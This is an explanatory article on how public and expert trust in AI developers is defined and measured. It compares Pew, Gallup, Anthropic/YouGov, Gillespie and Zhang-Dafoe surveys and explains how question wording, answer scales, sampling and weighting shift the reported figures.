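# Measuring Public and Expert Trust in AI Developers, and Its Uses in Governance

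## Trust, trustworthiness and confidence in an AI developer

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Many more businesses, including most banks with a chatbot on their website, only use the models and are not developers. Pollsters in many countries now ask the public how much they trust developers, and how much they trust governments and other institutions to manage what developers make. Some researchers ask AI experts similar questions. The results matter to governance because people draw conclusions from them, for example that the public wants tighter control of the companies, or that a government agency would be trusted no more than the companies it oversaw. Those conclusions depend on accurate measurement, and trust is hard to measure, partly because the word covers several different attitudes.

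### Trusting someone to do something

Trust is willingness to rely on someone to do a particular thing when they could let you down. This is close to the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper that much later research builds on. The paper describes a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, even if the truster cannot monitor or control them. Trust requires this vulnerability, so developers would need very little trust from anyone if a perfect outside inspection checked every new model before release.

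Trust is a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes this formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin and adds that people rarely trust anyone completely, whatever X is. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) gives everyday examples in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC lectures. A parent might trust a schoolteacher to teach arithmetic but not citizenship, and a patient might trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not a heart attack. When a pollster asks whether they trust teachers or doctors, such people have to average over these different tasks to answer.

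The question "Do you trust AI companies?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the companies would be trusted to do. That could be keeping conversations private, keeping the service running, admitting a dangerous flaw, or holding back a profitable model that failed its safety tests. If one respondent thinks of privacy and another of human extinction, and both answer "not much", the pollster counts their answers as the same. The question also doesn't specify which company, and the same person might hold quite different opinions of different firms.

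Answers to survey questions about trust can depend heavily on the task. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 47% said they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% said the same about making ethical decisions. These questions were about AI itself and not its developers, but the sample was the same and only the task differed.

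### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier research, which had proposed anywhere from one to ten grounds for trusting another party, and reduced them to three.

Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do them good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently pursued profit above all else would rate high on integrity only if the truster approved of that principle. For an AI developer, ability depends on whether its engineers can find out what a model will do and keep it under control. Benevolence depends on whether the company would accept a loss to spare other people harm, and integrity on whether it keeps its published commitments when a competitor makes that harder.

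The three grounds can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one of them can be enough to undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a continuum, however, and do not specify how low one ground can fall before trust is lost. They also include the truster's general propensity to trust, so two people with identical opinions of a company may still report different levels of trust in a poll. A low score therefore does not show why trust is low. Better test results might help if people doubt a developer's competence, but the same results may look like advertising if people doubt its motives.

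The model may not fully apply to AI developers, because it describes two specific parties inside an organisation, such as an employee and a manager. It predicts that integrity matters most early in the relationship, when the truster has little to go on but reputation, and that benevolence matters more as the two get to know each other. Most members of the public never get to know an AI developer in that way, so they presumably stay at the early stage, judging by news reports and by whether the company's actions seem to match its words. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) objects to a further extension of the model, from people to machines, because it is odd to credit a machine with benevolence. A company is an easier case, since people run it and their motives can be good or bad.

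### Trustworthiness, and trust in the right places

Trust is an attitude toward another party, and that party is trustworthy if it has the competence, honesty and motives that would justify trust. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of 172 papers on AI ethics, warns that making AI systems trustworthy does not by itself produce trust, because the truster still has to grant it.

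In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives examples of both misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust. Professionals had entrusted billions to Bernard Madoff, a fraudster, while some parents had refused their children a sound measles vaccine. Polls offer little protection against either mistake. They can show who is trusted, as in a 2007 British poll where 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. It is much harder to find out who deserves trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed. Nor can we infer that people deserve trust because many others trust them. O'Neill makes this point by rejecting an advertiser's suggestion that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

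O'Neill's best-known argument follows from this. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says, "More trust is not an intelligent aim." The aim should be more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. A twenty-point rise in trust in AI developers would be good news only if the developers deserved it.

O'Neill goes further and calls the empirical study of trust largely a distraction. This seems too strong as a general verdict, though it is hard to fault as a point about finding out who is trustworthy. People's attitudes can have effects whether or not they are well founded. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that regulators enforce their policies more successfully when citizens trust them. A government planning an AI agency would therefore want to know whether citizens would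 trust the agency, even if a poll on that question taught it nothing about which developers were honest.

O'Neill's goal resembles a more precise technical concept, warranted trust. Trust is warranted when it is caused by the other party's trustworthiness, so that it would fall if the trustworthiness fell. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) introduced this definition with users and AI models in mind. Its example is a user who trusts a model because the interface looks polished. Polish and accuracy often go together, since a well-funded project can afford both. But if someone quietly made the model worse without changing the interface, the user's trust would stay the same, so it was never warranted. The paper proposes testing for warranted trust in the same way, by measuring trust, changing the model's actual trustworthiness, and measuring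 trust again.

Under this test, a person who trusts a careful developer because of its pleasant logo has unwarranted trust, even though the developer will never betray it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" more broadly, to include both trust based on good evidence and trust that happens to be placed in a trustworthy person. The causal sense excludes trust that is right only by luck. It is also harder to check, because pollsters cannot make a company dishonest to measure how trust in it changes.

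### Reliance, confidence and legitimacy

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react when they are let down. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it fails, but people who trust a friend may feel betrayed when the friend fails them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers accept some such distinction but disagree about its basis. Katherine Hawley bases it on commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains her view with an example. If a colleague never agreed to bring lunch, someone who counts on them to bring it is merely relying on them. If the two had planned it together, the colleague would owe an apology for not bringing it. On this view, an AI developer that publishes a safety policy has made a commitment that people can trust it to keep,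 and they may feel betrayed if it doesn't.

Many surveys use the word "confidence" instead of "trust". Confidence is an expectation that an institution will do its task well. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose distinction Mayer and colleagues adopt, separated confidence from trust by whether a person considers the alternatives. Someone who leaves home each morning without a weapon, and without thinking about it, is confident, while someone who weighs the options and chooses to depend on another person despite the risk is trusting. Survey respondents probably do not make this distinction, but it can matter when interpreting their answers. For example, a person might believe there is a 90% chance that a developer will handle a dangerous model properly and still be unwilling to depend on the developer at those odds.

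Expectations can also be negative. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Nobody volunteers bad news to that boss because everyone can predict the punishment.

Legitimacy is a separate concept, meaning the accepted right to make decisions that bind other people. A footballer may accept a penalty from a referee he considers incompetent because he accepts the referee's right to award it. Conversely, someone might consider a developer the most skilled judge of its own model but deny that a private company may decide how much risk everyone else should bear. More evidence of skill would not answer that objection. Knowles and Richards connect legitimacy to enforcement, arguing that an institution's professed norms lose their standing when people see rule-breakers go unpunished.

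### The system, its developer, its users and the regulator

Suppose a hospital buys a tool for reading scans, built on a developer's model. The patient has to trust the system to read the scan correctly and the developer to have tested it and disclosed its weaknesses. She must also trust the hospital to use it only where it works, and a regulator to notice if any of the others fall short. She is trusting each of them to do something different, so she could trust the hospital and none of the others. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, make the general point that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable.

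For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Because attitudes may depend on how AI is used, they randomly assigned each person to questions about either generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general.

There is good evidence that the object of trust also matters. Bullock and colleagues analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that measured trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies separately. People with more trust in government tended to favour regulating AI, including slowing its development or banning some systems. People with more trust in the companies or the technology were less inclined to support restrictions. Combining the three measures into a single "trust in AI" score would have mixed attitudes associated with opposing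 views on regulation.

Distrust of one party can raise trust in another. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people may view AI favourably either because they think legitimate institutions can govern it, or because they think existing human institutions are corrupt or biased and hope AI will be less so. They cannot distinguish these explanations with their own data, but they cite an earlier study of content moderation in which distrust of humans increased trust in AI.

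Knowles and Richards argue that public trust in AI depends mostly on regulation. In their view, people mostly do not choose the AI they are subject to, and often cannot tell when a system is making a decision about them, let alone assess it. They can trust or distrust only the rules that govern AI and how those rules are enforced. If that is right, some of the distrust that people express towards developers is a complaint that nobody is checking those developers. The argument is theoretical, however, and a poll would have to ask about both developers and regulators to test it.

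### Using a chatbot and distrusting its maker

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults used AI chatbots and that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). These figures add up to 108%, so at least about 8% of adults were in both groups, and the overlap could be far larger. The totals don't show whether any daily users, who were 24% of adults, lacked confidence in these companies, but some plausibly could. Is it contradictory to use a chatbot every day while having little or no confidence in the companies that develop AI?

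O'Neill argues that where people have a choice, what they do is better evidence of trust than what they say, because they can say they distrust something without acting on it. People tell pollsters that they distrust water companies but still drink tap water, though they could boil it or buy bottled water if they were seriously worried. People can also find a recipe without a chatbot, so by her argument, choosing to use one is better evidence of trust than what they tell pollsters.

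A person can find a chatbot useful and think its maker reckless without contradiction. Someone who asks it for a recipe, reads it and sees that it makes sense has risked very little, and that risk concerns the chatbot's accuracy. The survey question was about the companies' responsibility, and it also covered companies that only use AI, so a respondent might have had an employer or an insurer in mind.

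People also have less choice than it seems. Some use a chatbot because their job requires it. More importantly, giving up chatbots does not protect anyone from a developer that releases something dangerous. O'Neill concedes that nobody can opt out of public harms, and that when people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Rising use therefore does not refute a poll showing that people distrust developers' conduct.

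Her argument still holds when what people say and what they do concern the same task. If someone says they would never trust a company with personal data but then pastes their medical records into its chatbot, their behavior is probably the better guide to whether they trust it, unless they are desperate or in a hurry.

### Trusting a firm's skill and not its motives

A person may think that a developer employs the best engineers in the world but will cut corners to beat its rivals. In the 1995 model, this person sees high ability, low benevolence and doubtful integrity. Whether they "trust the company" depends on the task. They may trust it to build a model that works but not to delay a profitable release. For some tasks, greater ability can make things worse, because a capable company with bad motives can build more dangerous systems and conceal more.

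A survey can identify this person if it has a separate question for each ground. The survey Bullock and colleagues used had one item on whether companies would put safety over profits, which is about motive, and another on whether they could control their AI, which is mostly about ability. Averaging the two would make a sharply divided opinion look moderate.

Philosophers disagree about whether trust in a firm depends on its motives if it behaves well. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, any motive is enough if the risk of being let down is low. Hardin requires the trusted party to have an interest in maintaining the relationship, and Baier requires goodwill. If a developer behaves well only because it fears enormous fines, the public could trust it on the first view, but on Baier's they would merely be relying on it. Mayer and colleagues would describe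 this as cooperation without trust, since the good behavior comes from the penalties rather than the firm's character. Policymakers who distrust a company's motives may therefore have reason to supervise it closely, but not necessarily to exclude it.

### Three decisions

Trust might count in three decisions. A government may have to decide which developers get a licence to build or sell advanced AI, which means trusting them to behave well for years, including in situations that no rule covers. It may have to decide whether a particular AI system can be released, which depends on whether the developer has tested it properly and reported the results honestly. Someone also has to decide whether a public agency, independent experts, an international body or the companies themselves will oversee developers. People are then asked to trust that overseer. In all three decisions, anyone who argues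 for counting the public's trust has to explain why the attitude itself should matter or show that it is a reliable sign of trustworthiness.

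## How surveys ask about trust, and how wording changes the answer

A trust item is a survey question that asks how much the respondent trusts a named actor to do a named task. Small changes to an item can change the result a lot. In surveys published in 2025 and 2026, between 25% and 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, and between 15% and about half trusted companies with it. The results varied this widely because the pollsters named different actors, asked about different tasks, offered different answer choices and combined the responses differently, not because public opinion changed that much in so short a time.

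### The parts of a trust item

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) is a topline, a document that gives a poll's exact question wording and the share of respondents choosing each answer. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". They could answer "a great deal", "quite a bit", "some", "not too much", "none" or "not sure".

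The group named in this item, "U.S. companies", is much broader than AI developers. Other pollsters use different terms. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on trust in "businesses". Anthropic (2026), in a survey YouGov ran for it, asked about "AI companies", which comes closest to AI developers. Gillespie and colleagues asked about "big technology companies", meaning firms such as Apple, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Huawei and Tencent.

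Pew's question about confidence in companies covers two tasks, to "develop and use" AI, and sets the standard as doing so "responsibly". The same survey asked about confidence in the US government to regulate AI "effectively". At least some confidence was reported by 33% for companies and 25% for the government, but this doesn't show that Americans expect companies to behave better, because a government can be responsible and still ineffective. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) uses a vaguer question, whether respondents trust a named AI brand to "do the right thing". Naming the brand makes the actor clear, but "the right thing" could mean anything from refunding a subscription to cancelling a dangerous model.

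The same answer can mean different things on different pollsters' scales. On Pew's scale, "some" is the middle of five answers. Morning Consult offers "a lot", "some", "not much" and "not at all", so "some" is on the favourable side and there is no middle. Comparing "at least some trust" across the two therefore means comparing the top three of five answers with the top two of four. The order of the answers may also matter, since people can favour whatever they read first. Pew therefore reversed its scale for some respondents, always keeping "not sure" last. It also randomised whether the question about companies or the one about the government came first.

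Finally, pollsters may give people information before asking a question. Gillespie and colleagues gave everyone a short, neutral description of AI, then described the use of AI assigned to that person. People in the healthcare group read that such systems improve the diagnosis of diseases such as cancer and help doctors choose treatments. They might then view AI developers more favourably than if they had just read about job losses.

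In 2026, by contrast, Pew dropped the one-sentence definition it had included in its question about how much people had heard about AI. The share who had heard "a lot" barely changed, from 47% in June 2025 to 48% in February 2026. But that share had risen by seven points in the ten months before June 2025, so the trend could be masking a small effect of the new wording.

### Zhang and Dafoe's survey of 2018

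An early survey of trust in the organisations that build and manage AI involved many of these choices. Zhang and Dafoe ran it online through YouGov between 6 and 14 June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and reported it in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its panel and kept 2,000 whose gender, age, race and education matched a random sample of US adults.

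Each person answered two questions about trust. The first was how much confidence, if any, they had in various actors "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". The second was how much confidence they had in actors to "manage the development and use of AI" in the public's best interests. For each question, the respondent saw five actors drawn at random from a list of 15. The two lists only partly overlapped, because the researchers thought some actors were inappropriate for one of the questions. The military, the CIA and university researchers appeared only as possible developers of AI, and state governments and the United Nations only as possible managers. Both lists included "tech companies" as well as Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon by name.

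The possible answers were "a great deal of confidence", "a fair amount", "not too much", "no confidence" and "I don't know". There was no middle answer, so anyone with an opinion had to lean one way.

Half of respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, compared with 49% for the US military and 44% for tech companies. For managing AI, 41% had that much confidence in tech companies and 26% in the federal government. Drawing five of the 15 actors for each respondent kept the questionnaire short, but only about 670 people rated each actor on each question, so the margin of error was about four points either way. The gap between tech companies and the federal government is far too large to be chance. The gap between researchers and the military could be chance, as could the three-point difference between trust in tech companies to develop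 AI and to manage it.

Zhang and Dafoe found that people had less confidence in each of five named firms to manage AI than in "tech companies" as a category. Facebook scored lowest. The survey took place two months after its chief executive testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak, although a small pilot in 2017 had already found unusually low confidence in the company. That scandal doesn't explain why Microsoft and Apple also scored below the category. Averaging the five firms couldn't have produced a score higher than all of them, so respondents must have had something else in mind, perhaps smaller firms or a vague sense of useful technology. Whatever the reason, a poll about "AI companies" is a poor guide to what people would think of a particular company that applied for a licence.

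The explanatory text probably raised the ratings of some obscure actors. Respondents could hover the mouse over an unfamiliar actor to read about it, and those who did so for OpenAI read that it "seeks to develop safe AI", which comes close to supplying the answer. The text also described OpenAI as a non-profit organisation, which it was at the time, so the 2018 result shouldn't be compared with views of the later company.

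Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge that both questions concern only the public-interest component of trust and suggest that later surveys should also measure competence, transparency and honesty.

### Counting the middle answer and "not sure"

When a scale has a middle answer, the pollster has to decide which side to count it on. Gillespie and colleagues used five answers, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and counted the middle one, "moderate confidence", as confident. By that count, 64% of people in advanced economies are confident in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. But 36% chose one of the two low answers, and 30% chose one of the two high ones. A headline could therefore accurately report either that nearly two in three people have confidence in big tech or that more people have low confidence in it than high.

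| Survey and actor | Below the middle | Middle answer | Above the middle | Total if the middle counts as trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US companies | 59% | 25% | 8% | 33% |
| Pew Research Center, US government | 67% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, big technology companies | 36% | 34% | 30% | 64% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, commercial organisations | 40% | 37% | 23% | 60% |
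| Gillespie and colleagues, national governments | 42% | 32% | 26% | 58% |

The Pew figures are for US adults in February 2026, and those from Gillespie and colleagues are for advanced economies between November 2024 and January 2025. Every result from Gillespie and colleagues in the table falls from a majority to a minority if the middle answer is not counted as confidence. Pew's results depend less on how answers are counted. Even on the most generous count, only a third of Americans trust companies with AI, although a newspaper would give readers a very different impression by printing 33% rather than 8%.

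The right count depends on what people mean by the middle answer. Some may mean that they have doubts, as a patient with only "moderate confidence" in a surgeon might well look for another one. Others may choose it because they have never thought about the matter and it seems the least committal option. Because their answers look identical in the data, the safest practice is to print all five shares and let readers add them up.

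People who have no opinion create a similar problem. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 7% chose it for the government and 6% for companies. Leaving out those people and the few who skipped the question would make little difference, raising the share with at least some confidence in companies from 33% to about 35%. Leaving them out matters much more for unfamiliar organizations. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, about one in five people answered "I don't know" about bodies such as the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups.

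Suppose 40% of respondents trust an organisation, 40% do not, and 20% don't know. Its trust score is 40% if the survey counts everyone, but 50% if it counts only those with an opinion. When everyone is counted, an obscure organisation can therefore score below a famous one even though fewer people distrust it. Anthropic keeps "don't know" answers in the total, which lowers the percentages it reports. Gillespie and colleagues report low, moderate and high shares that add up to 100%, so they either didn't offer a "don't know" option or excluded those answers.

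### Three figures for trust in the US government

One chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives two different figures for the share of Americans who trust their government to regulate AI. Ipsos found that 31% trusted it to do so "responsibly", the lowest share in any of the 30 countries it surveyed. In a global survey by the Pew Research Center, 44% of Americans trusted it to do so "effectively" and 47% did not. In a separate Pew survey of Americans in February 2026, 25% had at least some confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

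Timing cannot explain the 13-point gap between 31% and 44%, because Ipsos collected its answers between 21 March and 4 April 2025, and The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, dates the global survey to March 2025. Sampling error accounts for some of the gap, since Ipsos interviewed fewer than 800 people per country on average, and a national figure from a sample that size could be off by three or four points. The questions also applied different standards. People might think a government is capable of enforcing rules on AI and still doubt that it would use that power responsibly.

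The answer format may have affected the result, but probably in the other direction. Other items in the Ipsos survey were statements that people could agree or disagree with, and this one probably was too. Respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which would have raised the 31%.

The gap between 44% and 25% is more surprising, because both figures come from Pew, both concern effective regulation, and both seem to count "some" as trust. (The Next Web describes the 2025 measure as "at least some trust".) Timing can explain a little of the gap. Pew had asked its 2026 question once before, in August 2024, when 29% had at least some confidence. The global survey took place between those two readings, in spring 2025. Unless confidence rose sharply and then fell back, the same question would have produced between 25% and 29% then, which leaves at least 15 of the 19 points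 for other causes.

"Not sure" answers do not explain the gap between the two figures. Excluding people who gave no opinion changes the figures to about 48% and 27%, which widens the gap slightly. Survey mode (whether people answer on a screen or to an interviewer) is also unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the 2026 survey was mostly online.

The best remaining explanation for the difference is whom the questions asked about. In 2026 Pew asked about "the U.S. government", next to a question about companies, while the global survey had people rate their own country alongside the European Union and China. Americans who think little of their government may still prefer "the US" to China, and a list that includes China invites the comparison. The change from "trust" to "confidence" could also have contributed. Nobody can say how much each of these mattered, because they all changed together.

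The remaining figures are 31% from Ipsos and 25% from Pew in 2026. A decline of a few points over the year and ordinary sampling error could explain the difference, even though the two pollsters used different words. Surveys can also agree closely by coincidence, just as a large gap between them can be an artefact.

### Four figures for trust in companies

The figures for companies vary even more. The US figure from Gillespie and colleagues has to be inferred. They put the US in a group of countries where confidence in big technology companies ranges from 46% in New Zealand to 60% in France, counting "moderate" answers as confident. KPMG's *The American Trust in AI Paradox* (2025), a press release on the survey's 1,019 US respondents, lists big technology companies among the institutions that most Americans trust, so the US figure is probably above 50%.

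| Survey | Fieldwork and US sample | Actor | Task | Answers counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025; 51,993 people aged 16 and over | AI companies | Make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Not stated | 15% |
| Gallup | May 2026; 3,270 adults | Businesses | Use AI responsibly | "A lot", "some" | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026; 5,119 adults | US companies | Develop and use AI responsibly | "A great deal", "quite a bit", "some" | 33% |
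| Gillespie and colleagues | Nov 2024–Jan 2025; 1,019 adults | Big technology companies | Develop and use AI in the public's best interests | "Very high", "high", "moderate" | 46–60% |

Survey mode explains almost none of the difference between these results, since all four surveys ran wholly or mainly online. Timing explains little more. On Pew's question, 32% had at least some confidence in companies in August 2024 and 33% in February 2026, and both Anthropic and Gillespie and colleagues did their fieldwork between those dates. Gallup recorded a fall, but only from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026.

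Gillespie and colleagues asked about two kinds of company on the same scale, which gives a rough idea of how much answers change with the kind of company named. In advanced economies, 64% of respondents had moderate or high confidence in big technology companies, and 60% had it in commercial organisations such as retailers and banks. If the same holds in the US, the difference between "businesses" and "big technology companies" explains only a small part of the gap between 27% and more than 50%.

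The task named in the question seems to matter more. Bentley University and Gallup's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey 2026 Report* (2026) found that 41% of people trusted businesses to act in society's best interest. In the same survey, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, which is 14 points lower even though the actor, sample and week were the same.

Anthropic's figure for companies may also be so low because of the task it asked about. Anthropic asked about trusting companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, which depends partly on legitimacy, not only on competence or good motives. The figures for government are weak evidence for this. Anthropic found that 20% trusted the federal government to make these decisions, only five points below Pew's figure for effective regulation, whereas its figure for companies is 18 points below Pew's. If a stricter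 scale explained everything, the two gaps would probably be more similar. People expect governments to make binding decisions, but may see it as an intrusion when companies do.

This is weak evidence because Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the answer options for this question. If respondents ticked the institutions they trusted on a list, the shares would be lower than if they had rated each institution separately.

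Gillespie and colleagues can report a majority because they count "moderate" as confident. That decision doesn't explain why their figure is so far above Pew's, because Pew's 33% also includes the middle of a five-point scale. Without the middle category, the two still differ, with Pew's figure dropping to 8% and Gillespie and colleagues' to an average of 30% across advanced economies.

Something else must explain a gap of around 20 points. People may be more willing to report "moderate confidence" than "some", and without a "not sure" option, undecided respondents may have chosen "moderate confidence". The description of AI that respondents had just read could also have contributed, as could the choice of actor, although the 2018 results suggest that bringing famous firms to mind lowers trust. The two surveys also recruited their respondents differently, which may matter as much as any of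 these factors.

### Findings that survive a change of wording

Surveys of general views of AI can agree on the overall direction of opinion even when their wording differs. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data in November 2026, compared five US surveys that used random samples and asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative views than positive.

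The margin between negative and positive views depended on the question. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. Gallup found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, 9% thought the opposite, and 52% were in the middle. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, leaving at most 11% in between. Negative views outnumbered positive ones by more than four to one in Gallup's survey but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

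Mild optimists seem to choose a middle answer even more often than mild pessimists do, so when a survey offers one, the remaining answers lean further toward pessimism. The comparison is loose because Quinnipiac interviewed people two months earlier and by telephone.

The same check gives less consistent results for trust in companies. Pew, Gallup and Anthropic all find that only a minority of Americans trust companies with AI, however the answers are counted. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, slightly more people in the advanced economies as a group report low trust (36%) than high trust (30%), which agrees with the American surveys only if the middle answer is set aside. In emerging economies, high trust is more common, with 55% reporting high trust and 16% low.

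Survey results are therefore fairly reliable support for an argument that relies only on the claim that most Americans lack much trust in these companies, but not for a rule that sets a trust threshold. If a government licensed a developer only when half the public trusted it, the decision might depend on whether the pollster labelled the middle answer "some" or "moderate".

### Experiments on wording

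Comparing separate surveys can only narrow down the causes of a gap between their results. To measure the effect of wording directly, a pollster can run a split-sample experiment, giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of the same sample. The date, panel and mode are the same for everyone, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the wording.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey comes close to a wording experiment on the actor's name. Each person rated five randomly drawn actors, so the people who rated "tech companies" differed only by chance from those who rated Google, and the lower scores for named firms are a real effect of the names. The design's one flaw for this purpose is that the five actors appeared together in a grid, so some people will have judged "tech companies" with Facebook in the next row. Zhang and Dafoe also ran a proper wording experiment, asking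 whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management, but that question doesn't measure trust.

Gillespie and colleagues used random assignment to study trust in AI systems, not in the companies behind them. Answers also varied by task within the healthcare group, where 57% were willing to share information with an AI system but only 48% were willing to rely on what it told them.

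For questions about trust in AI companies, none of these pollsters reports an experiment on the task or the answer scale. It would not take an enormous sample. Suppose that about 30% of people trust companies under one wording, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed for each version is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,300.

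Pew could have used its February 2026 survey to measure how much of the gap between its 33% and Anthropic's 15% comes from the name of the actor alone, by asking one half of the sample about "U.S. companies" and the other about "AI companies". The sample was large enough, even allowing for the precision lost through weighting. Pew had also already split it at random into halves of 2,555 and 2,564 people, asking one half about Claude and Copilot and the other about Gemini and Grok.

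## Who answers the surveys and whether the answers compare

Splitting a sample at random shows how wording changes the answers of the people in it, but not whether those people resemble everyone else. Pew and Anthropic recruited their respondents in very different ways, and neither method guarantees a sample that represents the country. Comparing countries is harder still, because people in different places may use the same answer scale differently.

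### How Pew and YouGov find respondents

Pew uses a probability panel, which it recruits by random sampling so that nearly every adult has a known chance of being invited and nobody can volunteer. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew draws households at random from a Postal Service file that covers between 90% and 98% of the population, mails each one a letter, and asks the adult with the next birthday to join. Most members answer online, but 189 of the 5,119 people in the February 2026 survey answered by telephone, which allows Pew to include some people who can't or won't take surveys on the internet.

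Anthropic's 51,993 interviews came from YouGov's opt-in panel, whose members signed themselves up. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and race within each state to avoid interviewing too many graduates, for example. Quotas make a sample resemble the population on the chosen traits, but the sample still includes only people who are willing to take online surveys.

Both surveys then used weighting. If young men make up 5% of a sample and 10% of the population, weighting counts each of them twice. Pew starts from each member's chance of recruitment, adjusts the sample to match population figures for traits including party affiliation, and trims the most extreme weights so that no individual counts for too much. Anthropic lists only state, age, gender, education and race, whereas YouGov's weights for Zhang and Dafoe in 2018 also accounted for how people had voted.

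Axios (2026) reports, from a survey of company reputations, that Republicans are significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. A panel that matches the census on age and race but isn't balanced by party could therefore include too many Democrats and understate trust in those companies.

### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error measures how far a result might stray from the truth because a random sample happened to include some people and not others. For an answer that half the sample gives, the usual 95% margin is

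1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n),

where n is the number of interviews. For Pew's 5,119 interviews this comes to 1.37 percentage points. Pew reports 1.6, because weighting costs precision: when some people count double, the sample behaves like a smaller one. The design effect measures that cost, and it equals the square of the ratio between the two margins. Here it is (1.6 ÷ 1.37)², or about 1.4, so Pew's survey was roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 3,700 people.

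For Anthropic's survey, the formula gives a margin of 0.43 points, but the reported margin is 0.6, which implies a design effect of about 2. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 26,000 people. Much of the lost precision probably comes from aiming for about 1,000 interviews in most states regardless of population, so each Californian's answers must be weighted far more heavily than each Vermonter's. Margins for single states are much wider, reaching 9.1 points in Wyoming.

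The 0.6-point margin of error assumes random selection, but YouGov's members chose to join its panel. Suppose that, among people of the same age, education and race, those who trust AI companies are one and a half times as likely to join as those who don't. Anthropic's 15% would then correspond to a true figure of about 10.5%. If those who don't trust the companies were instead one and a half times as likely to join, the true figure would be about 21%. Either error is many times the stated margin. Ten times as many interviews would reduce the margin to 0.2 points but would not reduce the error from self-selection.

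Nobody knows whether joining is linked to trust in this way, or in which direction. Anthropic also defines the population it surveyed as people who use the internet, then weights the results to represent all residents aged 16 and over. Weighting can't supply the views of people who are never online, who may well see AI companies differently.

Pew recruits its panel through random invitations, which prevent people from volunteering themselves but not from declining. Of the members invited to the February survey, 87% took part, but the response rate is only 3% once it includes everyone who ignored the original letter or later dropped out. People who distrust institutions might be especially likely to ignore such a letter, which would leave them underrepresented in the survey.

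Survey researchers disagree about how much the type of panel matters. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, accepts in a May 2026 *Q&A* on threats to polling that opt-in polls can match probability polls on the opinions of all adults. She adds that some recent probability-based election polls were far off because of poor weighting. Enns and Marshall (2026) go further in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that the industry should stop treating random recruitment as a sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both opt-in and probability-based surveys, while Pew has invested heavily in probability-based surveys. The evidence against opt-in samples is strong when surveys measure young adults or rare opinions.

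### Bogus answers

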